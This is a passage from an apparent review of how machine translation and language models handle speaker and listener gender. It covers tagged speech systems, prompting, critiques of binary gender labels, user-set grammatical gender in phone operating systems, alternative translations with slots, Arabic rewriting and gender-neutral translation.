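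### When the voice and the tag disagree

Gaido and colleagues measured the gendered words themselves. The table gives gender accuracy, in per cent, for words that refer to the speaker.

| System | Italian, all | Italian, feminine | Italian, masculine | French, all | French, feminine | French, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no gender supplied | 56 | 34 | 80 | 56 | 32 | 80 |
| Multi-gender, with tag | 67 | 70 | 64 | 70 | 66 | 75 |
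| Specialised, two models | 87 | 80 | 95 | 86 | 79 | 94 |

The specialised systems improved accuracy by 30 or 31 points. Accuracy on feminine forms rose by 46 points in Italian and 47 in French, compared with about 15 and 14 for masculine forms. BLEU hardly changed. These gains are much stronger evidence than any of the BLEU results that supplying speaker gender helps get the grammar right.

The single model with a tag did much worse. It roughly doubled accuracy on feminine forms, but in Italian it got fewer masculine forms right than the original system, which had no gender information. The researchers think that adding a tag with randomly chosen starting values disturbed the model's masculine default, and that training didn't fully replace this default with reliable use of the tag. Both adapted systems could also be inconsistent within a sentence. For a woman who described herself as "a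 researcher, a professor", they wrote "chercheuse, professeur", with the first noun feminine and the second masculine.

A system that relies on a speaker's voice can choose the wrong gendered forms for some transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments. The TED corpus had almost no such speakers, so Gaido and colleagues simulated the situation by giving every speaker the opposite gender label and treating the forms for that label as correct. With a male voice and a feminine tag, the multi-gender system produced the feminine form only 46% of the time in Italian and 45% in French. With a female voice and a masculine tag, it produced the masculine form 38% of the time in Italian and 56% in French. It evidently used both the tag and the voice, so it would be of little use to someone who needs the tag to override the voice.

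The researchers conclude that the specialised systems rely only on the supplied gender. This is roughly true for masculine forms, where accuracy stayed at 94% when the voice was female, but overstated for feminine forms. In Italian, the model for women got 80% of feminine forms right with female voices but 65% with male ones, and in French its accuracy dropped from 79% to 60%. This model would serve a trans woman with a low voice better than the original system would, but not as well as it serves most other women.

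The most direct remedy is to train the system on examples in which the speaker's voice does not match the grammatical gender of the translation. Bansal, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems*, did this with a large Microsoft system for Spanish and Italian. They selected 2 million utterances containing words such as "I" and "my", and had GPT-4 write a masculine and a feminine version of each translation. They then adapted the system to work in three modes. The training examples for feminine mode paired both men's and women's voices with feminine translations, so the voice did not help predict the ending. Those for masculine mode paired both with masculine translations. The third mode chooses the forms from the voice.

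Before adaptation, the system got 10% of women's forms right in Spanish and 9% in Italian. When the user chose the mode, it produced the requested forms 87.5% to 90.2% of the time across all speakers. Bansal and colleagues don't give separate figures for voices that conflict with the chosen mode, but the test has about as many men as women, so an average of 87.5% for feminine forms in Italian implies at least roughly 75% for male voices, even if female voices scored 100%. Supplying the gender explicitly may also matter more for some newer speech systems. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) compared three systems and found that those with better overall translations retained less information about the speaker's gender and got fewer gendered forms right.

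### Telling a language model who is speaking

For text, language models have made most of this engineering unnecessary, because a prompt that includes "the speaker is female" requires no labelled corpus or special training. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested such prompts on the TED sentences in MuST-SHE whose gendered forms depend on the speaker. They compared the results with those of NLLB-200, a conventional multilingual translation system, using the old prefixes "MALE:" and "FEMALE:", and with Liu and Niehues's figures for the same system with separate training for each gender.

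| System and method | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (600 million parameters), no gender | 53.9 | 53.6 | 52.3 |
| NLLB-200, prefix | 77.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| NLLB-200, separate training | 86.9 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, no gender | 54.8 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, gender in the prompt | 94.9 | 94.0 | 89.8 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, no gender | 54.0 | 56.7 | 51.9 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, gender in the prompt | 96.5 | 95.3 | 94.4 |

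The language models were hardly more accurate than NLLB-200 until they were given the speaker's gender, which made them more accurate than the separately trained versions and slightly raised their COMET scores. Both language models are several generations old, so the largest current ones probably do at least as well.

The figures may make the method look better than it is, because gender accuracy excludes any translation without the expected word. Lee and colleagues used a language model to judge such translations too, after finding that it agreed with human annotators 93% of the time. They did this on a different collection, GATE, where the person of unspecified gender need not be the speaker. ChatGPT's gender accuracy there was 96.6% by the usual score. By the language model's judgements, it was 94.7% for the same translations, 79.9% for those the usual score excludes, and 90.6% overall.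 The judging model could only label a translation "accurate" or "inaccurate", so there was no separate category for a good paraphrase without any gendered form.

Feminine forms also remained harder. On GATE, ChatGPT got 96% to 99% of masculine forms right in the three languages, but 92% of feminine forms in Spanish, 81% in French and 78% in Italian. Llama 2 got only half of the Italian feminine forms right. Supplying the gender therefore greatly reduces the masculine default but doesn't remove it.

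Another problem is that labelling one person's gender can change the grammatical forms used for someone else. Lee and colleagues used WinoMT sentences that mention two people, with a pronoun revealing the gender of only one. When they told ChatGPT the other person's gender, and it differed from that of the person with the pronoun, Spanish accuracy for the person with the pronoun fell from 62% to 39%. When they stated both genders, it rose to 84%. The sentences were not about speakers, but the same error could easily occur in "I told my doctor that I was worried" if a label meant for "I" also changed the doctor's gender.

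Stating the gender can help even when the text already contains it. Lee and colleagues also tested pairs of sentences in which the first reveals a person's gender and the correct translation of the second depends on it. ChatGPT got 86% of feminine forms right in Spanish, 81% in French and 69% in Italian from this context alone, and 94%, 90% and 81% when the prompt also stated the gender. Context is less reliable when it conflicts with a stereotype. In the March 2026 study by Manna and colleagues, where the only clue was a pronoun, TowerInstruct got 65% of feminine forms right for jobs stereotypically held by women and 41% for jobs stereotypically held by men. Stating the speaker's gender might likewise help less for a woman who says "I am a mechanic", though Lee and colleagues give no breakdown by occupation.

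Small models follow instructions less reliably. When Merx and colleagues added free-text instructions to the prompt, the share of outputs from a 4-billion-parameter model that were in the wrong language or were not translations rose to 45.5% for Javanese. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, the share stayed below 0.6%.

A model can also lose the ability to follow such instructions when engineers train it to translate better. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B further on a million pairs of Spanish and English sentences. They then asked it to translate sentences about a person using the gender opposite to the one in the source, so it could only be correct by following the instruction. The method that best preserved general abilities lost 1.7 points on ordinary benchmarks, compared with 11.0 for standard training, but it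 preserved control over gender hardly any better. Only adding examples of gender instructions to the training data preserved that control, and the benefit didn't carry over to prompts with different wording. A company could therefore release a model with better translations and good benchmark scores without noticing that it had stopped using the gender the user had stated.

Success may also depend on whether the target grammar requires the information. *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) measured whether Hindi readers could still tell the gender of people whom the English marks as male or female. Hindi uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a fluent, grammatical translation can lose the gender. On the sentences the study targeted, one model preserved the gender 16.0% of the time by default and 14.6% when prompted to. Choosing, from several candidates, the translation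 that best kept the gender raised the rate to 31.7%. The people in these sentences were not the speakers, and Hindi grammar often doesn't require their gender to be marked. The high scores for French, Spanish and Italian come from sentences where the grammar usually requires a choice of gender.

### Using the gender only where the grammar needs it

Someone who wants gender only for agreement should want the label to change as little else as possible, but most of these methods don't ensure that. Vanmassenhove and colleagues tagged every sentence, including those where French needs no gendered form and the tag can affect only other choices. A line in a prompt can also affect those choices. The BLEU gain that Moryossef and colleagues got from adding "I said:" shows that even a few words with no information about gender can change the rest of a translation.

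Elaraby and colleagues partly avoided this with their list of English patterns. When they checked it on 1,000 sentences, 95% of those it selected needed a gendered form in Arabic, and it found 80% of all the sentences that needed one. Sentences the list didn't select went through the ordinary system, where the gender label couldn't affect the wording. But within a selected sentence, the label could still affect any word.

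Rewriting a finished translation gives tighter control. For their training data, Bansal and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to change only the words that mark the speaker's gender, and as few of them as possible. For a woman, "ci sono passato" (I've been through it) becomes "ci sono passata". With ten worked examples and a written explanation of each change, GPT-4 got the speaker's forms right 94% of the time in Spanish and 93% in Italian. Without the explanations, it sometimes changed forms that referred to other people in the sentence. A program can compare the two versions and flag any other difference, which isn't possible when the gender label is supplied before translation. The label can then change grammatical endings without affecting word choice, such as whether a woman "thinks" or "believes".

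## The case against sorting speakers into male and female

Rewriting a finished translation limits what a gender label can change, but the label usually still has only two values. Critics object that this excludes people who are neither male nor female, since neither value is right for them. They also object that it is reductive, because it treats everyone else as a typical man or a typical woman, although people's age, work, interests and the people around them also shape how they speak.

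### What a two-category study can find

Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, argued against research that starts from two categories. Their paper, which appeared in the *Journal of Sociolinguistics* in 2014, is about Twitter users, but the argument applies to any comparison of women's and men's language. In steps, it runs:

1. A study that records everyone as female or male can only compare those two groups.
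2. Whatever it finds will therefore be a difference between women and men, or the lack of one. It cannot find a third group, or another division that fits people's language better.
3. A result supports one way of dividing people over others only if the study could have produced a result that favoured another way.
4. So the results of such a study are not evidence that female and male are the right categories.

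The paper does not state the third step, but the argument depends on it. Bamman and colleagues call this kind of research a "house of mirrors" because its design guarantees that it will seem to confirm its own assumption.

This conclusion has limits, because a two-category study can still produce evidence against its own categories. If a classifier did no better than chance at telling women's texts from men's, the categories would be useless for describing how people write. If the classifier succeeds, the label carries some information, but success can't show that there are only two groups or that the members of each group resemble one another. Researchers who sorted people into "tall" and "short" would find that the tall ones weigh more on average, but this wouldn't show that people come in only two heights. Bamman and colleagues accept that two categories may be adequate for someone who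 only wants to predict gender from text, and they don't deny that the categories are socially real.

They also describe a case where a simple comparison of women and men misleads. Earlier research had found that women's writing has more features of personal involvement, such as "I" and "you", and that men's has more features of informational writing. In 2006, Herring and Paolillo found the same pattern in blogs, but it disappeared when they compared blogs of the same genre. Women more often wrote diary blogs, while men more often ran blogs that linked to other sites, and each genre had its own style. A translation system that learned the average style of women's blogs would make a woman's blog of links read more like a diary.

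### Twitter users who don't fit the pattern

Bamman and colleagues collected 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 users in the United States from the first half of 2011. They assigned each user the gender most common for their first name in US Social Security records. They first ran the kind of study they criticise, training a classifier on the 10,000 most frequent words. It identified users' gender with 88.0% accuracy, compared with 56% for always guessing "male". Women used about 40% more emoticons and abbreviations, and men mentioned people, teams and products by name about 30% more often.

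Next, the researchers used a clustering program to sort the users into 20 groups by vocabulary alone. The program started from random groups and repeatedly moved each user to the group with the most similar word counts. The researchers looked at the gender of each group only afterwards. Although there were equal numbers of men and women overall, 14 of the 17 groups with at least 100 users were at least 60% female or 60% male. So gender is related to how people write even when the analysis does not start from it.

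But several of these groups reverse the overall pattern. The table gives the number of words of each kind per 100 words.

| Users | Standard dictionary words | Non-standard words such as "luv" | Emoticons and abbreviations | Swear words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 74.2 | 3.55 | 4.28 | 0.47 |
| All men | 74.9 | 3.35 | 2.99 | 0.69 |
| Blogs and recipes (90% women) | 75.6 | 1.93 | 3.27 | 0.14 |
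| Television and film awards (63% women) | 77.1 | 1.82 | 1.84 | 0.52 |
| Sport (89% men) | 75.9 | 1.67 | 1.60 | 0.36 |
| Features of African-American English (74% men) | 69.0 | 11.16 | 5.95 | 2.32 |

Women as a whole use slightly more words like "luv" than men do, but the group with the highest share of women uses little more than half as many as the average man. A translation system that adapted one of these women's tweets to the average for women would add slang she doesn't use. The average for men would be slightly closer to her writing. Bamman and colleagues think this group may be older, since its most characteristic word is "hubs", short for husband. The last group in the table is mostly men, but uses far more non-standard words than women do on average. A male or female label can't represent such combinations of gender with age or race.

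The groups with a clear majority of women included 1,242 men, and those with a clear majority of men included 1,052 women. Together they make up about one in five people in these groups, based on the group sizes in the paper. Their social networks suggest that their unusual language is part of a consistent pattern in their lives rather than noise. The researchers counted two users as connected if each had addressed the other publicly, at least two weeks apart. Among the tenth of women whose language was most typical of women according to the classifier, 77% of connections were with women, compared with 40% among the least typical tenth. For men, the share of connections with men fell from 78% to 49%. The pattern could arise because people adapt their language to their friends, or because they find friends who share their interests and already write as they do.

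Bamman and colleagues chose the number of groups themselves, so their use of 20 is not evidence that people fall into 20 kinds. Their gender labels also have only two values. *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing* (Larson, 2017) notes that labelling people by first name leaves them open to criticisms like those they make of others, though it credits them with more caution and with finding patterns that cross the boundary between male and female. Their data show large differences among women and among men but contain no information about how non-binary people write, so they support the charge of reductionism much better than the charge of exclusion.

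### How translation data came to have two values

A careful procedure can produce two categories and then appear to confirm them, as in the parliamentary data of Rabinovich and colleagues. They labelled the gender of 3,586 members of the European Parliament in stages. Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, gave the gender of 2,618 members, and the paper reports 1,882 men, 736 women and no one else. The researchers labelled another 860 members using Genderize, which predicts gender from a first name and country, and AlchemyVision, which predicted it from a photograph. They labelled the last 108 by hand, as 92 men and 16 women.

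They report an overall accuracy of 99.88%, which implies about four errors. To get this figure, they checked 100 of the Wikidata labels by hand and found no mistakes. They then treated Wikidata as correct and measured the other two sources against it, which gave 99.6% for names and 99.1% for photographs. They assumed their own hand labels were right.

No stage of the procedure allowed a third value. The name and photo programs sorted people into male and female, and when either was less than 90% confident, the researchers discarded its answer and turned to another source. They treated an unclear case as one that needed more evidence, never as a person for whom neither label might be right. The accuracy figure of 99.88% can't reveal such a person either, because it measures whether different sources agree. If Wikidata listed a non-binary member as a man, and the programs classified the member's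 name and photograph as male, the procedure would count this as agreement. Nobody asked the members their gender, so the figure would be the same whether or not there was such a member.

Rabinovich and colleagues did one analysis that didn't start from gender. They reduced the frequencies of function words in the English texts to two dimensions and plotted the result. The texts separated clearly by whether they were originally English or translated from French, and less clearly by the speaker's gender. The researchers therefore tested original and translated texts separately, which made sense for their purpose. The result also fits the argument about categories, since a comparison of men and women would miss the strongest division in the data.

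Gaido and colleagues made a smaller claim with their labels, which cover only the gendered forms a speaker accepts. They chose not to detect gender from pitch, partly because women and children both have high voices and are hard to tell apart, and partly because a voice doesn't establish a transgender speaker's gender. Instead, they recorded the pronouns in speakers' TED profiles. This method allows a third value, and a few speakers' profiles used "they". The researchers left these speakers out of training, but their published data include information about every speaker, so others can count those left out.

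Bamman and colleagues' argument is weaker against labels of this kind. Someone who labels a speaker "she" and predicts "stata" makes a claim about one Italian participle, which the speaker could confirm or reject. But the exclusion remains in the finished systems. If a speaker's profile says "they", the operator has to choose either the model for women or the one for men.

### Definitions of gender in the research

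The parliamentary labels follow the usual practice in natural language processing (NLP) of treating gender as two categories. For *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) read 176 papers on gender bias to find out what their authors meant by gender. They collected 126 in mid-2020 and added a random sample of 50 published in 2020 and 2021. The share that treated gender as two categories fell from 94% (118 papers) in the first set to 82% (41 papers) in the second, and was 90% overall. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) gives the share as over 93%, which is the figure for the first set alone.

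More than half of the papers that Devinney and colleagues surveyed didn't clearly define gender. In 86 of them, the researchers could infer a rough definition only from the methods, and in another nine they couldn't infer one. Most methods relied on what Devinney and colleagues call the "folk" model, in which gender has two values, never changes and is determined by the body. Some papers used lists that count "uterus" as a gendered word by definition. Others dismissed "he gave birth" as meaningless, although some trans men give birth.

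About a fifth of the first set and a third of the second acknowledged that gender is not binary but used binary methods anyway. One paper chose two categories "to be compatible with existing datasets" and added that this was not a rejection of non-binary gender. Binary categories can therefore spread beyond a single study, because each new dataset copies the categories of earlier ones and adds to the number of datasets that later work has to match. Systems trained on such data can then omit non-binary gender too. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) quotes a 2021 paper by Dev and colleagues that describes this as a "cycle of non-binary erasure", which starts with applications trained on large binary-gendered corpora.

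Only about a dozen of the 176 papers dealt with machine translation, so the 90% figure describes the wider field. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers on translation itself. Of the 108 that explicitly discuss gender bias, 50 treat it as a purely technical or linguistic problem and don't consider its social causes or effects. Hobbs (2025) found a similar lack of definitions in 55 articles on bias relating to sexuality, most of which did not clearly define sexuality.

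*Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 86 papers in the field's main archive that explicitly discuss LGBTQIA+ people, and reports that the number has grown in the last few years. But 77% of them cover English, while only ten cover Italian and six French, where choosing the gender of adjectives about oneself is a daily problem. The papers also point out bias more often than they reduce it, and rarely involve LGBTQIA+ people. Because the survey only includes papers that mention queer people, it can't show how common binary categories still are in other papers.

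A better definition can be short. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) asked language models to guess the age and gender of an imagined child from a piece of writing. In one paragraph, it defines gender as the category the model attributes to the writer, distinguishes this from biological sex, and says that the researchers coded the answers as girl, boy or non-binary.

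### Where two categories are enough

A variable with two values is enough to choose between "stato" and "stata", but this grammatical argument for binary data doesn't show that every speaker should be assigned one of the two. The values "unknown" and "neither" are also useful, because they could prompt a system to look for a wording that fits any speaker, such as "mi paralizzò". Some speakers also use newer endings, such as the Italian "-ə". The grammatical argument applies only to gendered forms, so it doesn't support gendered style.

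A second defence is that small groups yield little data. Gaido and colleagues had 725 talks by women to train on and very few by speakers described as "they". The reference translations also contained no neutral wordings, so a third model would have had almost nothing to learn from. Devinney and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier study of news texts. Their category for gendered people who were neither men nor women contained mainly mixed groups, and they had to find another collection that included enough non-binary people.

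Three people are too few to justify training a separate model or reporting an average, but that is no reason to leave them out of the records. Researchers can also test a system without a large corpus by writing the sentences themselves. For *GENDEROUS* (2025), Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems wrote gender-ambiguous sentences about people in various occupations, some with a "their" that may refer to a non-binary person. *Beyond Binary Gender* (2024) tested three open language models and a multilingual translation model, and found markedly worse translations in non-binary contexts. Adding context about the gender terms to the prompt reduced the bias substantially but did not remove it. These models are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

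More data would not solve the problem of using gender labels for style. If a company trained a third gender tag on thousands of talks by non-binary speakers, the tag would give each of them the average style of a group whose members may have little in common. This would answer the objection that the labels exclude non-binary speakers, but the objection that they reduce people to their gender would then apply to non-binary speakers too. A third tag is useful when it specifies which grammatical forms the system should use or avoid.

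The best defence of binary gender labels is that they can expose unequal quality. Without them, Gaido and colleagues would have seen only the average accuracy of their original speech system, not how much worse it did on feminine forms. *What the Harm?* (2024) measured whether women get worse service by having people edit translations into feminine or masculine forms. Bamman and colleagues' argument doesn't count against such audits, because an audit can show that a system serves one group worse than another without assuming that there are only two groups or that women write alike.

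Even so, a binary audit can't find the gap that *Beyond Binary Gender* reports, and an average for all women can hide much worse results for some of them. The *WMT24 Test Suite* (2024), which tests how systems handle the gender of speakers and listeners, calls its own restriction to two genders "a serious ethical concern". A label that is good enough for an audit may not be good enough for translation. A few wrong labels among hundreds of speakers barely change an average, but a wrong label used to translate for one person affects every gendered form that person receives.

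## The case for letting speakers choose the forms used for them

People are usually the first to know when a gendered form used for them is wrong, so some researchers and companies start from the person's own preference. On this view, a translation system needs a person's preferred forms but not their gender. It can ask the user, show the possible forms and let the user pick, or use wording that doesn't mark gender.

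Recording a speaker as "female" in a database makes a claim about them, which may be false, whereas a speaker who chooses "feminine" in a settings menu is requesting particular forms. That request can differ from one language to another. The iPhone's contact card already allows for this. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, users add their pronouns separately for each language.

The sentence "I am angry with the lawyer" has four correct translations in Spanish, because the speaker and the lawyer can each take masculine or feminine forms. If both take masculine forms, it is "Estoy enojado con el abogado". "Enojado" becomes "enojada" if the speaker uses feminine forms, and "el abogado" becomes "la abogada" if the lawyer does.

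### Asking once and storing the answer

Android has supported stored forms of address since version 14. In Google's developer guide *Personalize your app's UI with grammatical gender*, the app asks users which grammatical gender they prefer, during setup or in its settings. It stores "feminine", "masculine" or "neuter" and shows the matching text. French users who have subscribed to something would see "Vous êtes abonnée", "Vous êtes abonné" or "Abonnement activé", which doesn't mark the user's gender. Google acknowledges that the neutral version changes the tone. In its example, users who haven't stated a preference also see the neutral text.

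Apple's *TermOfAddress*, a similar tool for apps on iOS 17 and later, has feminine, masculine and neutral settings, and developers can add others by listing the pronouns to use. In Apple's example, adding "xey" changes "They liked your post" to "Xey liked your post". This helps less with Spanish sentences such as "Estoy enojada" ("I'm angry"), which has no pronoun and marks gender on the adjective. A list of pronouns wouldn't be enough for a system to produce "enojade", with the "-e" ending that some Spanish speakers use.

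Both tools choose between texts that a developer has written about the user. They don't translate what the user writes, but a translation app could use the same kind of setting. If the user's setting were "feminine", the app would begin its translation of "I am angry with the lawyer" with "Estoy enojada", and it would use feminine forms for the user in later sentences without asking again. The setting wouldn't determine whether the lawyer should be "abogado" or "abogada".

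One objection is that a setting discloses something about the user. Google and Apple both limit which apps can read it. On Android, a preference given to one app applies only to that app, and only privileged apps that come with the phone can read the system-wide value, according to Google's *GrammaticalInflectionManager*. On Apple devices, an app receives the value "unspecified" if the user has either set no preference or chosen not to share it, so the app can't tell which, according to Apple's *userMorphology*. When iPhone users share their contact card, it leaves out their pronouns by default.

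These limits protect the setting, but the translation can still reveal which form the speaker uses. Anyone who reads "Estoy enojada" learns that it is the feminine, which the English sentence didn't show. Someone might want that form with friends and a neutral wording with an employer, so users need an easy way to change the setting for a single conversation.

A more practical objection is that most people don't change default settings. Suppose a system gets 10% of the adjectives about a woman right by default and 95% once she has stored a preference. If one woman in ten uses the setting, average accuracy for women rises only to 18.5%. If the app asks everyone during setup and eight in ten answer, it rises to 78%. The timing of the question therefore matters about as much as how the app uses the answer.

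Speakers who never open the settings get the default, which is usually masculine. A neutral default, as in Google's French example, would be fairer to them, if the system can produce one.

### Showing the alternatives

Google Translate began to show feminine and masculine translations together in December 2018. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) described the method for sentences in Turkish, which has one pronoun for "he" and "she". A classifier detects whether the sentence leaves a person's gender unspecified. If it does, the system requests three translations, with a feminine tag, a masculine tag and no tag. It then checks that the feminine and masculine versions differ only in gender.

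This last check addresses the main worry about gender tags, that they also change a speaker's style. In Johnson's example, one version had "really" where the other had "actually". The system rejects such a pair and shows the single default translation. The translation model produced the requested gender 99% of the time, but because the checks were strict, users saw both versions for only about 60% of the sentences that needed them.

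According to Google's current help page, Translate offers feminine and masculine versions of single words in several languages, and of short phrases and sentences in fewer. Those are the only two labels, and the feature doesn't work with every Translate option. Google has since added alternatives for idioms and colloquial phrases, with tips on when to use each (Sheets, 2026, *Get more context and understand translations more deeply*). A similar tip could explain the difference between "enojado" and "enojada".

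Two versions are too few when a sentence mentions more than one person. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier methods made everyone in the sentence masculine or everyone feminine. For "I am angry with the lawyer", such a method would offer "Estoy enojado con el abogado" and "Estoy enojada con la abogada". Neither is correct for a woman who is angry with a male lawyer.

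The number of versions grows quickly. "I am angry with the lawyer and the judge" refers to three people of unspecified gender. With two forms for each person, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 translations, and an all-masculine and an all-feminine version cover only two of them. With a third form, such as the Spanish "-e", there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which is more than anyone wants to read through to find the right one.

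Garg and colleagues avoid this by producing one translation with slots. The shorter sentence would become "Estoy (enojado / enojada) con (el abogado / la abogada)". The system links each slot to the person it describes. When two slots describe the same person, as in "la secretaria estaba enojada" (the secretary was angry), choosing the feminine fills both, so the user can't get "la secretaria estaba enojado". Three people then require three choices, or two if the app has already stored the speaker's form.

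To train this system, the researchers started with two small datasets for each language. The first had about 12,000 English sentences, labelled to show whose gender was unspecified, and they used it to train a tool that finds such people. The second had about 50,000 translations that already contained slots. They used these to train a second tool, which writes an all-masculine and an all-feminine version of an existing translation. Merging the two versions produces the slots, and a third tool, also trained on the translations, links each slot to a person. The researchers ran the tools over a large ordinary corpus and trained a translation model on the result. This model writes the slots itself, so the tools are no longer needed.

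In the table, precision measures what share of the sentences given alternatives needed them, and recall measures what share of the sentences that needed alternatives got them. The last two columns show the gap between the BLEU scores for masculine and feminine translations. A larger gap means a stronger bias.

| Target language | Precision | Recall | BLEU gap, ordinary model | BLEU gap, model with slots |
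|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.3% | 92.0% | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| Portuguese | 92.2% | 94.4% | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Italian | 93.7% | 89.4% | 11.6 | 3.2 |
| French | 87.3% | 86.7% | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| German | 86.7% | 87.5% | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| Russian | 80.7% | 77.2% | 5.3 | 1.5 |

The Italian result is impressive because none of the initial examples were in Italian. General translation quality stayed the same for German and Spanish and fell by 0.3 to 0.7 BLEU points for the other four languages.

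The model was better at detecting when a sentence needed slots than at filling them. Only 62.4% of its Spanish slots matched those in the human translations. Some of the mismatches are probably harmless differences in wording, since the figure was 88.1% when the tools added slots to a human translation. Errors in linking slots to people matter more to users. In Spanish, the model linked 92.5% of slots to the right person, so about one choice in thirteen would change a word that describes somebody else.

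Apple uses the method in its Translate app. Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* dates the feature to iOS 17 and lists translation from English into Spanish, French and Portuguese. Users choose a masculine or feminine form separately for each person. The examples are people identified by nouns, such as a doctor and a nurse. Apple lists neutral forms and non-binary identities as future work.

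Slots don't slow the system down, but choosing between forms takes the user time that live speech doesn't allow. Google brought real-time headphone translation to the iPhone in March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Google Translate iOS App Gets Real-Time Headphone Translation* (2026). A listener who hears "Estoy enojada" can't look at a menu first, and a voice that reads out both forms would soon become hard to bear. Either the speaker must have stored a preference beforehand or the system must find neutral wording. Storing a preference raises the question of disclosure again, because Google processes these translations on its own servers.

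Offering alternative translations doesn't always give the choice to the person being described. An English speaker writing to a Spanish client can pick "enojada" for herself, and she is the right person to do so. But if the client pastes an English email into a translation app, the client picks the form for the writer. Nobody has asked the writer, so the gender in that translation is ascribed, however carefully the app presents the options. In both cases, the gender of the lawyer mentioned in the message is ascribed too.

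### Rewriting for a chosen speaker and listener

The listener's form is especially important in Arabic. In the subtitle sample that Elaraby and colleagues examined, the listener's gender affected about ten times as many sentences as the speaker's. In *User-Centric Gender Rewriting*, Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2022) built a system that rewrites a finished Arabic sentence for a chosen speaker and listener.

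In Arabic, the sentence "I am angry with the lawyer, as you know" varies with the gender of both speaker and listener. "Angry" is "ghadib" or "ghadiba", depending on the speaker, and the verb in "as you know" is "ta'lam" or "ta'lamin", depending on the listener. The two choices are independent, which gives the four combinations that *The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting* (2022) set as its targets. A rewriter should change only those words.

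The system combines hand-written rules with a neural model. On unseen test data, it scored 88.42 out of 100 on a measure that penalises unnecessary changes more heavily than missed ones. This weighting is right for the purpose, because a user who asks for "ghadiba" wants the rest of the sentence left unchanged. Alhafni and colleagues also used the system to correct the output of commercial translation software. The method doesn't require access to the translation model, so a company could add it to software bought from someone else.

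*The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter* (2022) presents a web tool where users enter Arabic or English text and choose the gendered forms for "I", "you" or both. The tool highlights the gendered words so that users can check what their choice changed. It doesn't handle third persons, so a lawyer mentioned in the text keeps whatever form the translation gave. The user also chooses the listener's form, which is safe when writing to a friend but a guess when writing to a stranger.

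### Adding a form that is neither masculine nor feminine

The methods above mostly offer two forms. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020) added a neutral option in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn’t Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*. They tagged individual nouns, rather than whole sentences, as masculine, feminine or neutral. With a neutral tag on "lawyer", the Spanish output would contain "abogad-" with placeholders for the ending and the article. Software could replace these with whichever forms the person uses, such as "le abogade". The researchers chose placeholders because they didn't want to prescribe one new ending when such endings vary between groups and change over time.

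Their scheme covered articles and nouns, plus a possessive pronoun in German. To write "Estoy enojade", a system would also need a placeholder for adjectives.

They first had to stop a tag from spreading to other people. They adapted an existing model using a few hundred simple sentences, such as "the trainer finished his work", and tested it on WinoMT sentences with two people. When each training sentence contained one tagged person, the model got 69.0% of the tagged people right in Spanish, up from 49.6%. But the share of second people whose form matched the tag rose by 26.4 points, because the model had learned to apply the tag to everyone. When the training sentences contained two people with different tags, accuracy reached 80.6% and the spread fell to 0.3 points.

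Tests by Lee and colleagues showed that language models still have some of this trouble, so a speaker who asks for "enojada" in a prompt should check whether the request also affected the gender used for the lawyer.

The neutral tag worked less well than the other two. On sentences where every tagged person should have had the neutral form, the best version got 56.5% right in Spanish and 27.3% in German. The unadapted systems, whose training data did not include the placeholders, had scored about 4% and 3%. The German version also extended the neutral form to a second person in many sentences. The researchers think the main difficulty was that most of the neutral job titles were missing from the model's training data. This was a small experiment with a 2020 model, so it is better evidence that a third form is possible than of how well a current system would produce one.

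### Wording that needs no gendered form

A system can also avoid choosing a gendered form. "Siento enojo" (I feel anger) works for any speaker. It is harder to mention the lawyer without marking gender. "Siento enojo hacia quien lleva mi caso" (I feel anger towards whoever is handling my case) avoids both gendered forms, but it is stiffer and two words longer than the ordinary translation, and it assumes that the lawyer works for the speaker.

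Professional translators rarely choose the same neutral wording. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) paid three translators per language to neutralise the same 200 sentences. Their solutions were identical in 11% of cases in Spanish, 9.3% in German and 14.9% in Greek. For "pensioners", the Italian versions included "pensioned people", "retired people" and "those receiving a pension". A score based on matching words would count most of these as wrong.

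The sentences belong to mGeNTE, a test of gender-neutral translation from English into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. It extends GeNTE, an earlier test for Italian alone. For each language, it has 1,500 sentences from the European Parliament. Half of them state a person's gender, for instance with "he" or "Mrs", and the translation should keep it. The other half don't state it, and their translations should be neutral. The test can therefore also detect a system that neutralises everything, including a sentence in which a speaker calls herself a woman.

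Savoldi and colleagues prompted five language models to label each sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it. They used GPT-4o to evaluate the translations, and its results matched those of human annotators 92% of the time. A translation counted as neutral only if it was neutral about every person it mentioned.

The models labelled the sentences well, with average scores (combining precision and recall) of 0.88 to 0.94 out of 1. They also translated gendered sentences reliably. But for most combinations of model and language, a "neutral" label did not reliably lead to a neutral translation, and the models often wrote a masculine or feminine one instead. Llama 3.3 70B was the best at labelling, while Qwen 2.5 72B was the best at producing neutral translations. Results were weakest for Italian and Greek.

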